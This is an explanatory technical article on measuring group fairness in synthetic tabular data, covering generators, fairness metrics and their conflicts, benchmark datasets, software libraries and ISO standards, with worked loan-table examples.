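# Group fairness in generative models of tabular data, and how latent representations encode protected attributes

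## Tables, generators and protected attributes

Research on group fairness in generative models of tabular data examines how artificial records about people reproduce, widen or narrow differences between groups such as women and men. A generator is a model that learns how often each combination of values occurs in a table (the joint distribution of its columns) and draws new rows from that distribution. If women in the original table earn less than men, an accurate generator copies that difference into its rows, and a classifier trained on those rows tends to learn it.

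Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet. Usually each row describes one person and each column one attribute. The columns have different types, such as a number for age, a category for occupation, and a yes or no for repayment. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that the same value can mean quite different things in two tables, whereas a word means much the same thing from one document to the next. This is part of why neural networks took longer to work well on tables than on text or images.

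A common reason to make synthetic tables is to share data. A bank or hospital that cannot give its records to outside analysts can fit a generator to them and release the artificial rows instead. Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data*, describe the field as a tightrope, because rows that resemble the originals too closely can leak information about real people and rows that don't resemble them are useless. Synthetic rows are also used for augmentation, to fill out a rare class such as fraud or loan default. Generators can also correct bias. Challagundla, Dorodchi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, formulate this as sampling rows conditional on an attribute having a chosen value, which lets the data owner generate as many rows from a small group as from a large one.

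### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute, written S, is a column such as sex, race or age group, where unequal treatment based on it is restricted or objectionable. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex and marital status. A proxy is a column, or a combination of columns, that predicts the protected attribute better than chance. Proxies are often useful for other purposes. A postcode helps a lender locate a borrower, but in a segregated city it also predicts the borrower's race fairly well.

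Take an invented table of 1,000 loan applicants with three columns: group, district, and whether the applicant repays.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Repay | 420 (60%) | 90 (30%) | 510 |
| Live in the northern district | 560 (80%) | 60 (20%) | 620 |
| Live in the southern district | 140 (20%) | 240 (80%) | 380 |

Deleting the group column, a policy that researchers call fairness through unawareness, leaves the district column, which still predicts group. Guessing "group 0" for every northerner and "group 1" for every southerner is right for 560 of the 700 people in group 0 and 240 of the 300 in group 1. That is 80% of each group, so the balanced accuracy, the average of the two groups' shares of correct guesses, is also 80%. Balanced accuracy is a better measure here than plain accuracy, because guessing "group 0" for everybody has a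 plain accuracy of 70% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is chance.

Another common measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If group 1 counts as positive, and southerners score 1 and northerners 0, a random positive-negative pair is ranked correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and tied with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

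Suppose also that within each group repayment is equally common in both districts. District then helps predict repayment only because it helps predict group. Even so, 354 of the 620 northerners repay (57%), against 156 of the 380 southerners (41%). A lender who sees only the district, and lends wherever repayment is likelier than not, approves the whole north and refuses the whole south. This approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, a gap of 60 points between groups whose repayment rates differ by 30. If the lender could also see the group column, the same rule would approve everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1, so deleting the column does reduce the gap. But nobody who receives the table without that column can compute the two approval rates and notice the gap that remains.

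Real tables have dozens of columns, and several weak proxies for a protected attribute can combine into a strong one. A generator is trained to learn these associations.

### Differential privacy

Many generators, especially those that statistical agencies use, come with a formal privacy guarantee. Differential privacy requires that any property of the output be about equally likely whether or not a given person's record was in the input. Formally, for any two tables T and T′ that differ in one person's record, and any set O of possible outputs of the algorithm M,

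P(M(T) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(T′) ∈ O) + δ,

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1 one person's record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1 (leaving δ aside), and at ε = 1 by about 2.7.

Algorithms usually meet the requirement by adding random noise. Adding or removing one applicant changes a count by at most one, and noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to hide that change. The count of 60 northerners in group 1 would be off by about 1 on average at ε = 1, and by about 10 at ε = 0.1. Each further count uses up more of the budget. For neural networks, the usual method limits each record's influence on a training step and adds noise to the step.

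### How the generators work

One family of generators builds its model from marginals, which are tables of how often the values of one, two or three columns occur together. Counting every combination of all the columns would leave most cells nearly empty, and the noise added for privacy would outweigh the counts. PrivBayes, as Cormode and colleagues explain, arranges the columns in a Bayesian network, a graph in which each column depends on a few others, and chooses the links greedily by how much information they add. MST scores pairs of columns by their mutual information (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) and keeps the tree of links with the highest total, along with some three-way counts around it. In the loan table, group and district share 0.24 bits, group and repayment 0.06, and district and repayment 0.02. Noise aside, the tree therefore links district to group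 and group to repayment. In each round, AIM picks the marginal expected to improve accuracy most, measures it with noise and refits the model.

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, train two neural networks against each other. *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to tables as CTGAN. Its generator turns random noise into a row, while a second network, the critic, learns to tell real rows from artificial ones, and the generator learns to produce rows that are harder for the critic to distinguish. A generator can omit rare categories with little penalty, so CTGAN picks a column and a category at each training step, weighting categories by the logarithm of their frequency, and requires the generator to produce a row with that category. When it picks the group column of the loan table, group 1 comes up about 47% of the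 time instead of 30%. This change applies only during training, and sampling afterwards is meant to restore the original shares. GANs are unstable to train, and Cormode and colleagues report that under differential privacy most of them have difficulty reproducing even the frequencies of values in single columns, which count-based models reproduce accurately.

TVAE, which Xu and colleagues built for comparison with CTGAN, is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder is a network that takes a row and outputs a mean and a spread for each of 128 numbers. The model draws a vector Z, the latent representation, from that distribution, and a second network, the decoder, turns Z back into a row. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder when its output differs from a standard normal distribution. Because of this penalty, the model can generate rows by decoding vectors of 128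 standard normal numbers, and the results should look like real rows. For the decoder to reconstruct an applicant's district, the encoder has to keep the district in Z, so Z also contains information about the applicant's group.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data. *TabDDPM* (Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) applies them directly to the columns of a table. At each of 100 or 1,000 steps, it adds a little Gaussian noise to numerical columns and gives each category a small chance of being redrawn at random, until a value such as an applicant's district is completely random. A network learns to reverse these steps, and generation starts from pure noise. For classification tables, TabDDPM takes the label as given, such as whether an applicant repays, and generates the rest of the row to match.

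*Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces TabSyn, which moves the diffusion into a latent space. Zhang and colleagues first train a variational autoencoder that turns each column, numerical or categorical, into a short vector and models the relations between columns. They then join these vectors into one and train a diffusion model on the joined vectors. To make a new applicant, the diffusion model generates a latent vector in fewer than 20 steps and the decoder converts it into column values. The diffusion model can learn the distribution of the latent vectors even if it isn't close to normal, so Zhang and colleagues relax the penalty for departing from a normal distribution during training to favour accurate reconstruction. TabSyn's error was 86% lower than the strongest competing method's for single-column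 distributions and 67% lower for pairwise correlations.

A language model can also generate rows as text. *Language Models are Realistic Tabular Data Generators* (Borisov, Seßler and colleagues, 2022) introduced GReaT, which turns each record into a sentence such as "Age is 26, Income is 50K, Gender is Female", shuffles the order of the clauses, and fine-tunes a pretrained model on the sentences. The fine-tuned model can complete a row from any starting clause. Because the sentences include the column names, the model can also use anything it learned about gender and income in pretraining, which may make the generated data better or worse.

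Tabular foundation models are the newest family. They are trained once on many tables and can then be used on a new table with little or no further training. The best known is TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues trained on around 100 million artificial datasets. It takes a whole table as context and predicts a missing column in a single pass. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) handles a million rows and 6,000 columns, up from 1,000 rows and 100 columns in the first version. As *From Data to Program* (2026) notes, though, TabPFN is mainly a predictor, and it generates data through an extension that predicts one column after another.

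Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* that the order of those columns matters. For example, age and income might be unrelated in a table but both affect repayment. If the repayment column comes first, TabPFN draws age given repayment, and then income given both. Among people who repay, age and income are related, and unless the model's estimates are exact, some of that relation remains in the generated table. The generator can therefore make income a proxy for age, which it was not in the original data.

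Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) concede in *TabFORGE* that earlier foundation models have not consistently matched generators trained on a single dataset. Their system uses the early and middle layers of a TabPFN model as a fixed encoder, runs diffusion on the resulting vectors and trains a new decoder to turn them back into columns. Older generators remain the standard of comparison. For example, *TabGift* (2026), which presents another foundation model for generation, compares it with CTGAN, TVAE and TabDDPM.

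Work on latent representations applies only to some of these systems:

| Generator | Encoder from row to vector | What stands in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes, MST, AIM | No | Noisy counts |
| CTGAN | No | Random input noise, tied to no real person |
| TVAE | Yes | 128 numbers per row |
| TabDDPM | No | A noisy copy of the row's own columns |
| TabSyn | Yes | One vector per column, joined together |
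| GReaT | No separate one | The language model's internal activations |
| TabPFN | Yes, for each cell | Embeddings, with no decoder that rebuilds the row |
| TabFORGE | Yes, borrowed from TabPFN | One vector per column |

### Scoring a released table

The usual test of a synthetic table's usefulness is to train a classifier on it and test that classifier on records of real people that the generator never saw. The analyst then compares the result with that of a classifier trained on the real training rows. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) includes this test among the standard measures for synthetic tables, along with fidelity and privacy leakage.

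The results depend on the choice of classifier and target column. Kotelnikov and colleagues argue for a strong, well-tuned classifier, because averages over weak ones can mislead. *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) compared 13 generators on 29 datasets, scoring them on how well classifiers could predict the usual target and, separately, every column from the others. SMOTE, an old method that interpolates between neighbouring rows, scored 0.91 on the usual target of the real-world datasets but only 0.41 across all columns. TabDDPM showed the opposite pattern (0.27 and 0.72), TabSyn did well on both (0.76 and 0.73), and GReaT was weak on both. For fairness, the score across all columns is arguably more relevant, since the links between a protected attribute and its proxies need not involve the target.

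### Benchmark datasets

Most fairness experiments on tables use a handful of public datasets. Adult holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census survey, with 14 columns for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and colleagues describe its faults in *Retiring Adult* (2021). The $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile of US incomes at the time, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so a classifier that predicts "no" for every woman is correct for about nine in ten of them. Measured unfairness on Adult therefore depends heavily on where its creators happened to set the threshold. Adult also contains proxies for protected attributes, such as the relationship column, which can reveal a person's sex through the values "husband" and "wife" even after the sex column is deleted.

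COMPAS is named after a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the data, which cover some 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. The label records whether the police charged someone with a new offence within two years, not whether they committed one, and policing differs between neighbourhoods and races. The economist Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica had also kept reoffenders whom its own two-year cutoff should have excluded, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%.

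Ding and colleagues proposed replacing Adult with the American Community Survey (ACS), which the US Census Bureau runs every year. Their software turns the survey into several prediction tasks, including income, employment and health insurance, and the largest has more than a million rows. ACS is far bigger and more recent than Adult. However, its answers are self-reported, the Bureau caps the highest incomes to protect privacy, and the standard income task keeps Adult's $50,000 threshold. Group differences also vary a good deal between states and years, so results reported "on ACS" in two papers may be based on quite different data.

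## How group fairness is measured on synthetic data

Most group fairness metrics compare how often a classifier approves or misclassifies members of each group. Suppose a lender trains a classifier on synthetic applicants and then tests it on the 1,000 real applicants in the loan table. The classifier uses district and other columns, such as income and past debts, because district alone would predict repayment less well. Y is 1 if an applicant repays, and Ŷ, the classifier's prediction, is 1 if the lender approves the applicant.

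| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (true positive) | 360 | 60 |
| Approved, doesn't repay (false positive) | 40 | 12 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negative) | 60 | 30 |
| Refused, wouldn't have repaid (true negative) | 240 | 198 |

Accuracy is almost the same in the two groups (85.7% and 86.0%), but most of the other rates differ.

### Approval rates and error rates

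Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

The lender approves 400 of 700 people in group 0 (0.571) and 72 of 300 in group 1 (0.240). The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between these rates, 0.331, and the demographic parity ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, 0.42. With more than two groups, the ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest, as in *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026), which presents a fairness-aware diffusion generator. A small gap can accompany a low ratio. If a lender approves 2% of one group and 1% of another, the gap is only 0.01 but the ratio is 0.5.

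Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s), so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Here the rates are 360/420 = 0.857 and 60/90 = 0.667, a gap of 0.190. Equalized odds also requires equal false-positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = s), which are 40/280 = 0.143 and 12/210 = 0.057, a gap of 0.086. The equalized odds gap is usually defined as the larger of the two gaps (0.190), though some researchers average them (0.138). The equalized odds ratio is the smaller of the true-positive ratio (0.78) and the false-positive ratio (0.40).

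Predictive parity requires equal precision, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = s), which means that approved applicants in both groups are equally likely to repay. Precision is 360/400 = 0.90 in group 0 and 60/72 = 0.83 in group 1.

All of these figures depend on where the lender sets the cutoff for approval. Most classifiers output a score, and a lender can raise the cutoff later to cut losses. Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, therefore require P(score ≥ t | S = s) to be the same in both groups at every threshold t. In their experiments, they average the absolute gap between the groups over 101 thresholds between 0 and 1. All three work for MOSTLY AI, a company that sells synthetic data software.

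### Conditional parity and counterfactual fairness

Some differences in approval rates have an explanation that people may accept. If women apply to more competitive courses than men, a university can admit fewer women overall without treating them worse on any course. Conditional parity allows for this by comparing only people who have the same values r in a set of admissible columns R:

P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, S = 1) for every r.

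van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, point out that this criterion has two familiar special cases. If R is empty, it becomes demographic parity. If R contains every column except the protected attribute, it becomes fairness through unawareness.

The choice of R can determine the result. The lender in the previous section, who approved everyone in the north and refused everyone in the south, had an approval gap of 0.60. But the lender treated both groups identically within each district, so the conditional gap given district is zero. Treating district as admissible would therefore excuse redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people from certain areas. Whether a column should be admissible can't be calculated from the table.

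Counterfactual fairness applies to individuals. It requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to the other group:

P(Ŷ_{S←s} = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←s′} = y | X = x, S = s) for every outcome y and group s′.

X stands for the person's other columns, and Ŷ_{S←s′} is the prediction after changing the group to s′ and updating everything that group membership influences. If group influences where people live, an applicant from the south might have lived in the north had she belonged to group 0, and the district rule would have approved her. The rule then fails this criterion even though it meets conditional parity given district.

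Testing for counterfactual fairness requires a causal model. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Synthetic Data Generation*, Abroshan, Khalili and Elliott used records of 21,790 US law students and assumed that each student's unobserved knowledge of law affects their grades and test scores. They estimated this knowledge, changed the student's race in the model, recomputed the grades and scores, and compared the predictions before and after the change. Nobody can observe the grades and scores a student would have had as a member of another race, so the result depends on whether the assumed model is correct.

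### What to measure: labels, predictions or the latent representation

A released table contains outcomes but no predictions. Analysts can still apply demographic parity to it by putting the outcome label Y in place of Ŷ. *FairGAN* (2018), an early fairness-aware generator, defines parity separately for a labelled table and for a classifier. The label gap is 0.30 in the loan table and 0.199 between men and women in Adult. The same substitution is useless for equal opportunity because the true-positive rate becomes P(Y = 1 | Y = 1), which is 1 in any table. Both van Breugel and colleagues and Abroshan and colleagues therefore exclude equal opportunity from the criteria that a generator can impose on its labels.

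Analysts can measure a classifier's fairness by training it on the released synthetic table and testing it on real people's records, as they do for utility. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) uses the same classifier and real test records to compute both AUC and the demographic parity gap. This takes little extra work, but *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) found fairness results for only two of the seven tabular generators it audited. The demographic parity gap also needs a baseline, because a classifier trained on real records is often unfair too. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compares classifiers trained on original data with classifiers trained on differentially private synthetic data, each with and without a fairness correction.

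Demographic parity requires only the predictions and each test person's group. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) stress in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that equalized odds and predictive parity also require the true outcomes. Outcome data are often unreliable, as in COMPAS, or missing. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so in practice it couldn't fill in the last two rows of the table above.

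A latent representation Z contains no decisions or outcomes, so the counterpart of demographic parity is that Z is independent of S, meaning that no probe can predict the group from Z better than chance. One measure of this is the probe's balanced error rate, which is 1 minus its balanced accuracy. *FairGAN* applies this measure to a table's columns rather than to Z. A linear classifier that predicted sex from the other columns had a balanced error rate of 0.154 on Adult and 0.386 on FairGAN's synthetic version, where chance is 0.5. A stronger classifier might have predicted sex more accurately.

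This approach suits data owners who don't know what others will predict with their data. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy for Fair and Private Data* (2025), for example, introduces a generator that removes the protected attribute from its latent space without reference to any prediction task. If the best possible probe predicts group from Z with balanced accuracy b, no classifier that uses only Z can have a demographic parity gap above 2b − 1, because its decisions could also be used to guess the group. The same bound holds for ordinary columns. In the loan table, district gives b = 0.80, so the limit is 0.60, which the district rule reaches. The bound doesn't cover error rates, so a classifier that uses a representation independent of group can still violate equalized odds.

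The following table lists what each criterion requires besides the group column:

| Criterion | Labels in the released table | Classifier tested on real people | Latent representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Outcome column | Predictions only | Nothing more |
| Conditional parity | Outcome and admissible columns | Predictions and admissible columns | Admissible columns |
| Equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity | Trivially met | Predictions and true outcomes | Outcome column |
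| Counterfactual fairness | Outcome column and causal model | Predictions and causal model | Causal model |

### Why the criteria conflict

When base rates differ, no useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. Write p for a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR for its true-positive and false-positive rates. Then

approval rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

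If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the approval gap is (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. If the lender had group 0's TPR and FPR in both groups, the gap would be 0.714 × 0.30 = 0.214. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, and in the second case the classifier is no better than random selection. Bargh and colleagues give a mortgage example in which 33% of one group and 10% of the other repay. The bank preselects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group, so TPR, FPR and the selection rate are all 30% in both groups, but choosing applicants at random would do just as well.

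The conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity follows from an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR.

The first factor is 1.5 in group 0 and 0.43 in group 1, so if precision and TPR are equal across the groups, group 0's false-positive rate must be 3.5 times group 1's. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold if one accepts this difference. Equalized odds rules out this difference, and *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) explains that it can hold together with predictive parity only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even a perfect classifier would fail demographic parity here, because it would approve 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1.

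*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, precision is similar in the two groups (73.1% and 68.5%), but the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brings both of its error rates close to the first group's. Chouldechova's identity implies that the second group's precision then drops to about 54%.

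Demographic parity and predictive parity can both hold, but only if the groups' true-positive rates (TPR) are inversely proportional to their base rates (p), as *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows. Precision equals TPR × p divided by the approval rate, so if both groups have the same precision and approval rate, they must also have the same TPR × p. In the loan table, the lender could then approve at most half of group 0's good borrowers.

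These results are about exact equality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models roughly met the conflicting criteria when small gaps were allowed. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that the more the groups' base rates differ, the more fairness one must give up to keep the same predictive signal. It also proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as a vector. Each criterion checks that vector in a single direction, so a difference can always remain in a direction that the list leaves out.

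A generator can change the base rates in synthetic data. If both groups repay equally often in the released table, a classifier may meet every criterion on held-out synthetic rows. Among the real applicants the base rates are still 60% and 30%, so the conflict returns when the lender uses the classifier on them. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring example in which resampling to equalise base rates seemed to achieve parity, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

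### Tables with equal outcomes can train unfair classifiers

Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues (2022) tested this problem in a workshop paper, *Fair Synthetic Data Does not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*. They used TabFairGAN, a GAN with a training penalty on the difference in outcome rates between groups, and varied the strength of the penalty. At most penalty strengths, the synthetic tables had small demographic parity gaps, but classifiers trained on them could still have large gaps on real data. The exceptions were weak penalties, which left the tables unfair, and very strong ones, at which the generator collapsed to the most frequent outcome.

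The results that Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, had published with the generator show the same pattern. These are averages over five training runs:

| Dataset (protected attribute) | Gap in the original data | Gap in the synthetic table | Classifier's gap on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.195 | 0.009 | 0.082 |
| Bank marketing (age) | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.060 |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.258 | 0.009 | 0.208 |
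| Law school (race) | 0.302 | 0.024 | 0.153 |

Rajabi and Garibay blamed proxies for their result on COMPAS, where they predicted the tool's own risk score. One column, the defendant's supervision level, had a correlation of 0.757 with that score.

Adding an income column to the loan table shows how this can happen. Suppose that 75% of high earners and 25% of low earners repay, whatever their group, and that 70% of group 0 but only 10% of group 1 are high earners. The repayment rates are then 60% and 30%, as before. The data owner copies group 1's repayers until there are 3.5 times as many, which raises that group's rate to 60% and closes the label gap. In the new table, 77% of high earners and 45% of low earners repay. A lender who doesn't see the group column, and lends when repayment is more likely than not, still approves only high earners. Among real applicants, that means 70% of group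 0 and 10% of group 1. Krchova and colleagues call such tables "naively fair". TabFairGAN's penalty also involves only the group and outcome columns, so it may leave income associated with both group and repayment.

Randomising the group column is an even easier way to get a table with no label gap. If the data owner shuffles that column in the loan table, about 51% of each group repays and group is unrelated to district. But district still predicts repayment, so a lender trained on the table learns the district rule, with its gap of 0.60 on real applicants. *FairGAN* includes this experiment on Adult. With randomly assigned sex, the label gap was 0.0025, and a linear classifier had a gap of 0.0018 on synthetic test rows. On real people its gap was 0.158, not much below the 0.178 of a classifier trained on real data. The FairGAN model, which also changes the other columns, reduced the gap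 on real people to 0.046.

van Breugel and colleagues therefore define a table's fairness relative to the population on which people will use the classifier. A synthetic distribution P′ is fair with respect to a real distribution P if the most accurate predictor trained on P′ meets the chosen criterion on P. If P and P′ are the same, randomising or deleting the protected attribute makes any table fair. The recipient of a released table often has no real records and can only run this uninformative version of the test.

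Abroshan and colleagues use a definition of fairness based on the synthetic table's labels and prove bounds on the gap between groups in a classifier's predictions. On the synthetic data, this gap can exceed the gap in the labels by an amount that grows with the classifier's error rate and is larger when one group is small. The bound for real data has another term, which grows with the distance between the synthetic and real distributions. Closing a larger label gap requires moving the synthetic data further from the real data, which weakens the guarantee. Privacy noise can have a similar effect. *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models* (2021) found that classifiers trained on differentially private synthetic data tended to be less fair on real test data than on synthetic test data.

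### Uninformative tables also pass

A table can also pass fairness tests because nothing can be learned from it. Suppose the data owner shuffles the repayment column of the loan table instead of the group column. About 51% of people now repay in each group and each district, so the label gap is close to zero. A lender who predicts the majority outcome approves everyone. The approval, true-positive and false-positive rates are all 1 in both groups, so the lender meets demographic parity and equalized odds exactly, with an AUC of 0.5. Only predictive parity fails, because precision equals the groups' original base rates of 0.60 and 0.30.

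Weak generators get some of their fairness by losing information that a classifier needs. In *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024), a classifier trained on TabFairGAN's table had a smaller demographic parity gap than one trained on real data (0.042 against 0.058), but its AUC was only 0.501, against 0.677 for real data. Van Breugel and colleagues found that a plain GAN with no fairness constraint reduced the gap on Adult from 0.180 to 0.089, while AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.567. A fairness score therefore means little without a utility score from the same classifier and test data. Even with both scores, some of the improvement may come from lost information. Researchers can check this by adding random label noise to an ordinary table until its accuracy matches, then comparing the gaps.

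### Several attributes, small groups and random seeds

A classifier can satisfy parity for each protected attribute and still be unfair to people with particular combinations of them. In a town with equal numbers of men and women in each of two equally large racial groups, a lender who approves all the men of one race and all the women of the other approves 50% of each sex and 50% of each race. But the lender approves everyone in two of the four combinations of race and sex, and no one in the other two. Many experiments would not detect this disparity. Angelozzi and Arcolezi, for instance, restrict their benchmark to a single protected attribute with two values, partly because the fairness software they use supports only that case.

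Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, examine every subgroup that the protected attributes can form. They ask whether synthetic data represents each subgroup as faithfully as the others. This is a separate meaning of fairness, but the procedure can be used for other meanings too. For each subgroup, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its odds of appearing in the synthetic data to its odds of appearing in the real data, and run a significance test. Testing 40 subgroups at a 5% significance level would produce about two false alarms by chance, so they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups.

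Small groups also make the metrics unreliable. In the loan example, the true-positive rate of 0.667 in group 1 comes from 90 people and has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the lender had tested on a fifth of the applicants, the rate would come from 18 people and the margin would be about 22 points. The equalized odds ratio of 0.40 depends on just 12 false positives in group 1, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7. Krchova and colleagues chose datasets in which the disadvantaged group had more than 1,000 people in the held-out data, a size that most intersectional subgroups don't reach.

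The difference between the highest and lowest rates grows with the number of groups even when the classifier is fair. If a lender decides 2,000 applications by coin toss and then sorts the applicants into 40 subgroups of 50, the highest and lowest approval rates will typically be about 30 percentage points apart.

Results also vary from one training run to the next, because generators start from random numbers and draw their rows at random. Over Rajabi and Garibay's five runs, the classifier's gap on the bank data averaged 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.056. The near-zero gap in their synthetic COMPAS tables, 0.009, had a standard deviation of 0.102. They average signed differences, so a table that favours one group can cancel out a table that favours the other. With a standard deviation of 0.102, a typical COMPAS table would have a gap of around 0.08 in one direction or the other,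 and a data owner usually releases only one table. Krchova and colleagues avoid the cancellation by taking absolute values before averaging over ten synthetic tables. *FairGAN*'s gap of 0.046 on real people is an average over five tables with a standard deviation of 0.042, so one release might have almost no gap and another might have twice the average.

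## The metrics that software, technical standards and law prescribe

No law or technical standard sets a fairness metric specifically for synthetic tables. Software libraries have established some of the formulas, technical standards mostly regulate procedure, and the best-known legal threshold comes from US hiring law.

### Software libraries

Two open-source Python libraries are in wide use. The user of AIF360, which IBM released, names one group as privileged and another as unprivileged, and the library subtracts the privileged group's rate from the other's. A negative result means that the unprivileged group does worse. The other library began at Microsoft, and its guide, Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, describes functions that need no such choice because they compare the highest rate with the lowest. For the loan classifier in the previous section, with group 0 as the privileged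 group, the results are:

| Quantity | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in approval rates | `statistical_parity_difference`: −0.331 | `demographic_parity_difference`: 0.331 |
| Ratio of approval rates | `disparate_impact`: 0.42 | `demographic_parity_ratio`: 0.42 |
| Larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates | `equalized_odds_difference`: 0.190 | `equalized_odds_difference`: 0.190 |

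The libraries agree here apart from a minus sign, but they can diverge. If the user names group 1 as the privileged group, the `disparate_impact` ratio becomes 2.38, and a check that looks only for values below 0.8 misses the disparity. Results can also differ when there are more than two groups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one racial group, 90% of a second and 30% of a third, and the second and third are equally large. If an AIF360 user names the first group as privileged and pools the other two as unprivileged, the difference is zero, while the Fairlearn difference is 0.60.

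AIF360 also includes `average_odds_difference`, which averages the signed gaps between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. The two gaps can cancel, so a value of 0 does not guarantee equal odds, although the documentation says it "indicates equality of odds". If a lender approves 80% of good borrowers and 10% of bad borrowers in group 0, but 70% and 20% in group 1, the average is 0 even though both rates differ by 10 percentage points. A second version in the library averages the absolute values, which prevents the gaps from cancelling.

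One name can also refer to two quantities, as in AIF360, where `disparate_impact` is both the ratio of outcome labels in a dataset and the ratio of predictions. In the loan example, the first is 0.50 and the second is 0.42. If a publisher reports only a "disparate impact", readers cannot tell whether it describes the table or a classifier, and TabFairGAN's results showed that the two can differ widely.

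Differences and ratios can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose one version of the loan classifier approves 60% of group 0 and 45% of group 1, and a stricter version approves 10% and 5%. The stricter version has the smaller gap (0.05 against 0.15) but the worse ratio (0.50 against 0.75). Counting refusals instead of approvals leaves both gaps unchanged but gives the stricter version the better ratio (0.95 against 0.73). Publishing each group's approval rate avoids the problem, since readers can then calculate any of these figures.

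The worked example in the Fairlearn guide has 18 people in three groups. Its equalized odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible value, and this depends on three people. The classifier is wrong about both people in group a whose true outcome is negative, and right about the only such person in group b. The function returns a single number with no margin of error, so users have to check the group sizes themselves.

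### Technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027) in 2021. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. It leaves fairness undefined, on the ground that the concept depends too much on social and ethical context. One of its examples is a policy of rejecting every candidate, which treats all groups alike but would seem unfair to the qualified candidates. That policy would satisfy every group metric the report defines.

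ISO/IEC (2021) defines four metrics: demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality. Predictive equality means equal false-positive rates and is easy to confuse with predictive parity, which the report doesn't define. The user chooses the groups, justifies the metric and sets the allowable difference, delta, before testing. The report suggests no value for delta. With a delta of 0.20, the loan classifier would pass on equalized odds and fail on demographic parity, and with 0.15 it would fail on both. The report mentions synthetic data once, alongside up-sampling, as a way to reduce bias.

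ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, is a technical specification that contains requirements, although following it is voluntary. Its final draft requires an organisation to set and justify quantitative acceptance criteria before it evaluates a system, and to explain any difference in performance between groups. It refers to the 2021 report for metrics and prescribes no threshold. Its list of remedies includes data augmentation but does not name synthetic data. It also requires test data to be representative and separate from the training data. This favours testing on held-out data from real people, because synthetic rows may differ from the population in ways that matter for the evaluation.

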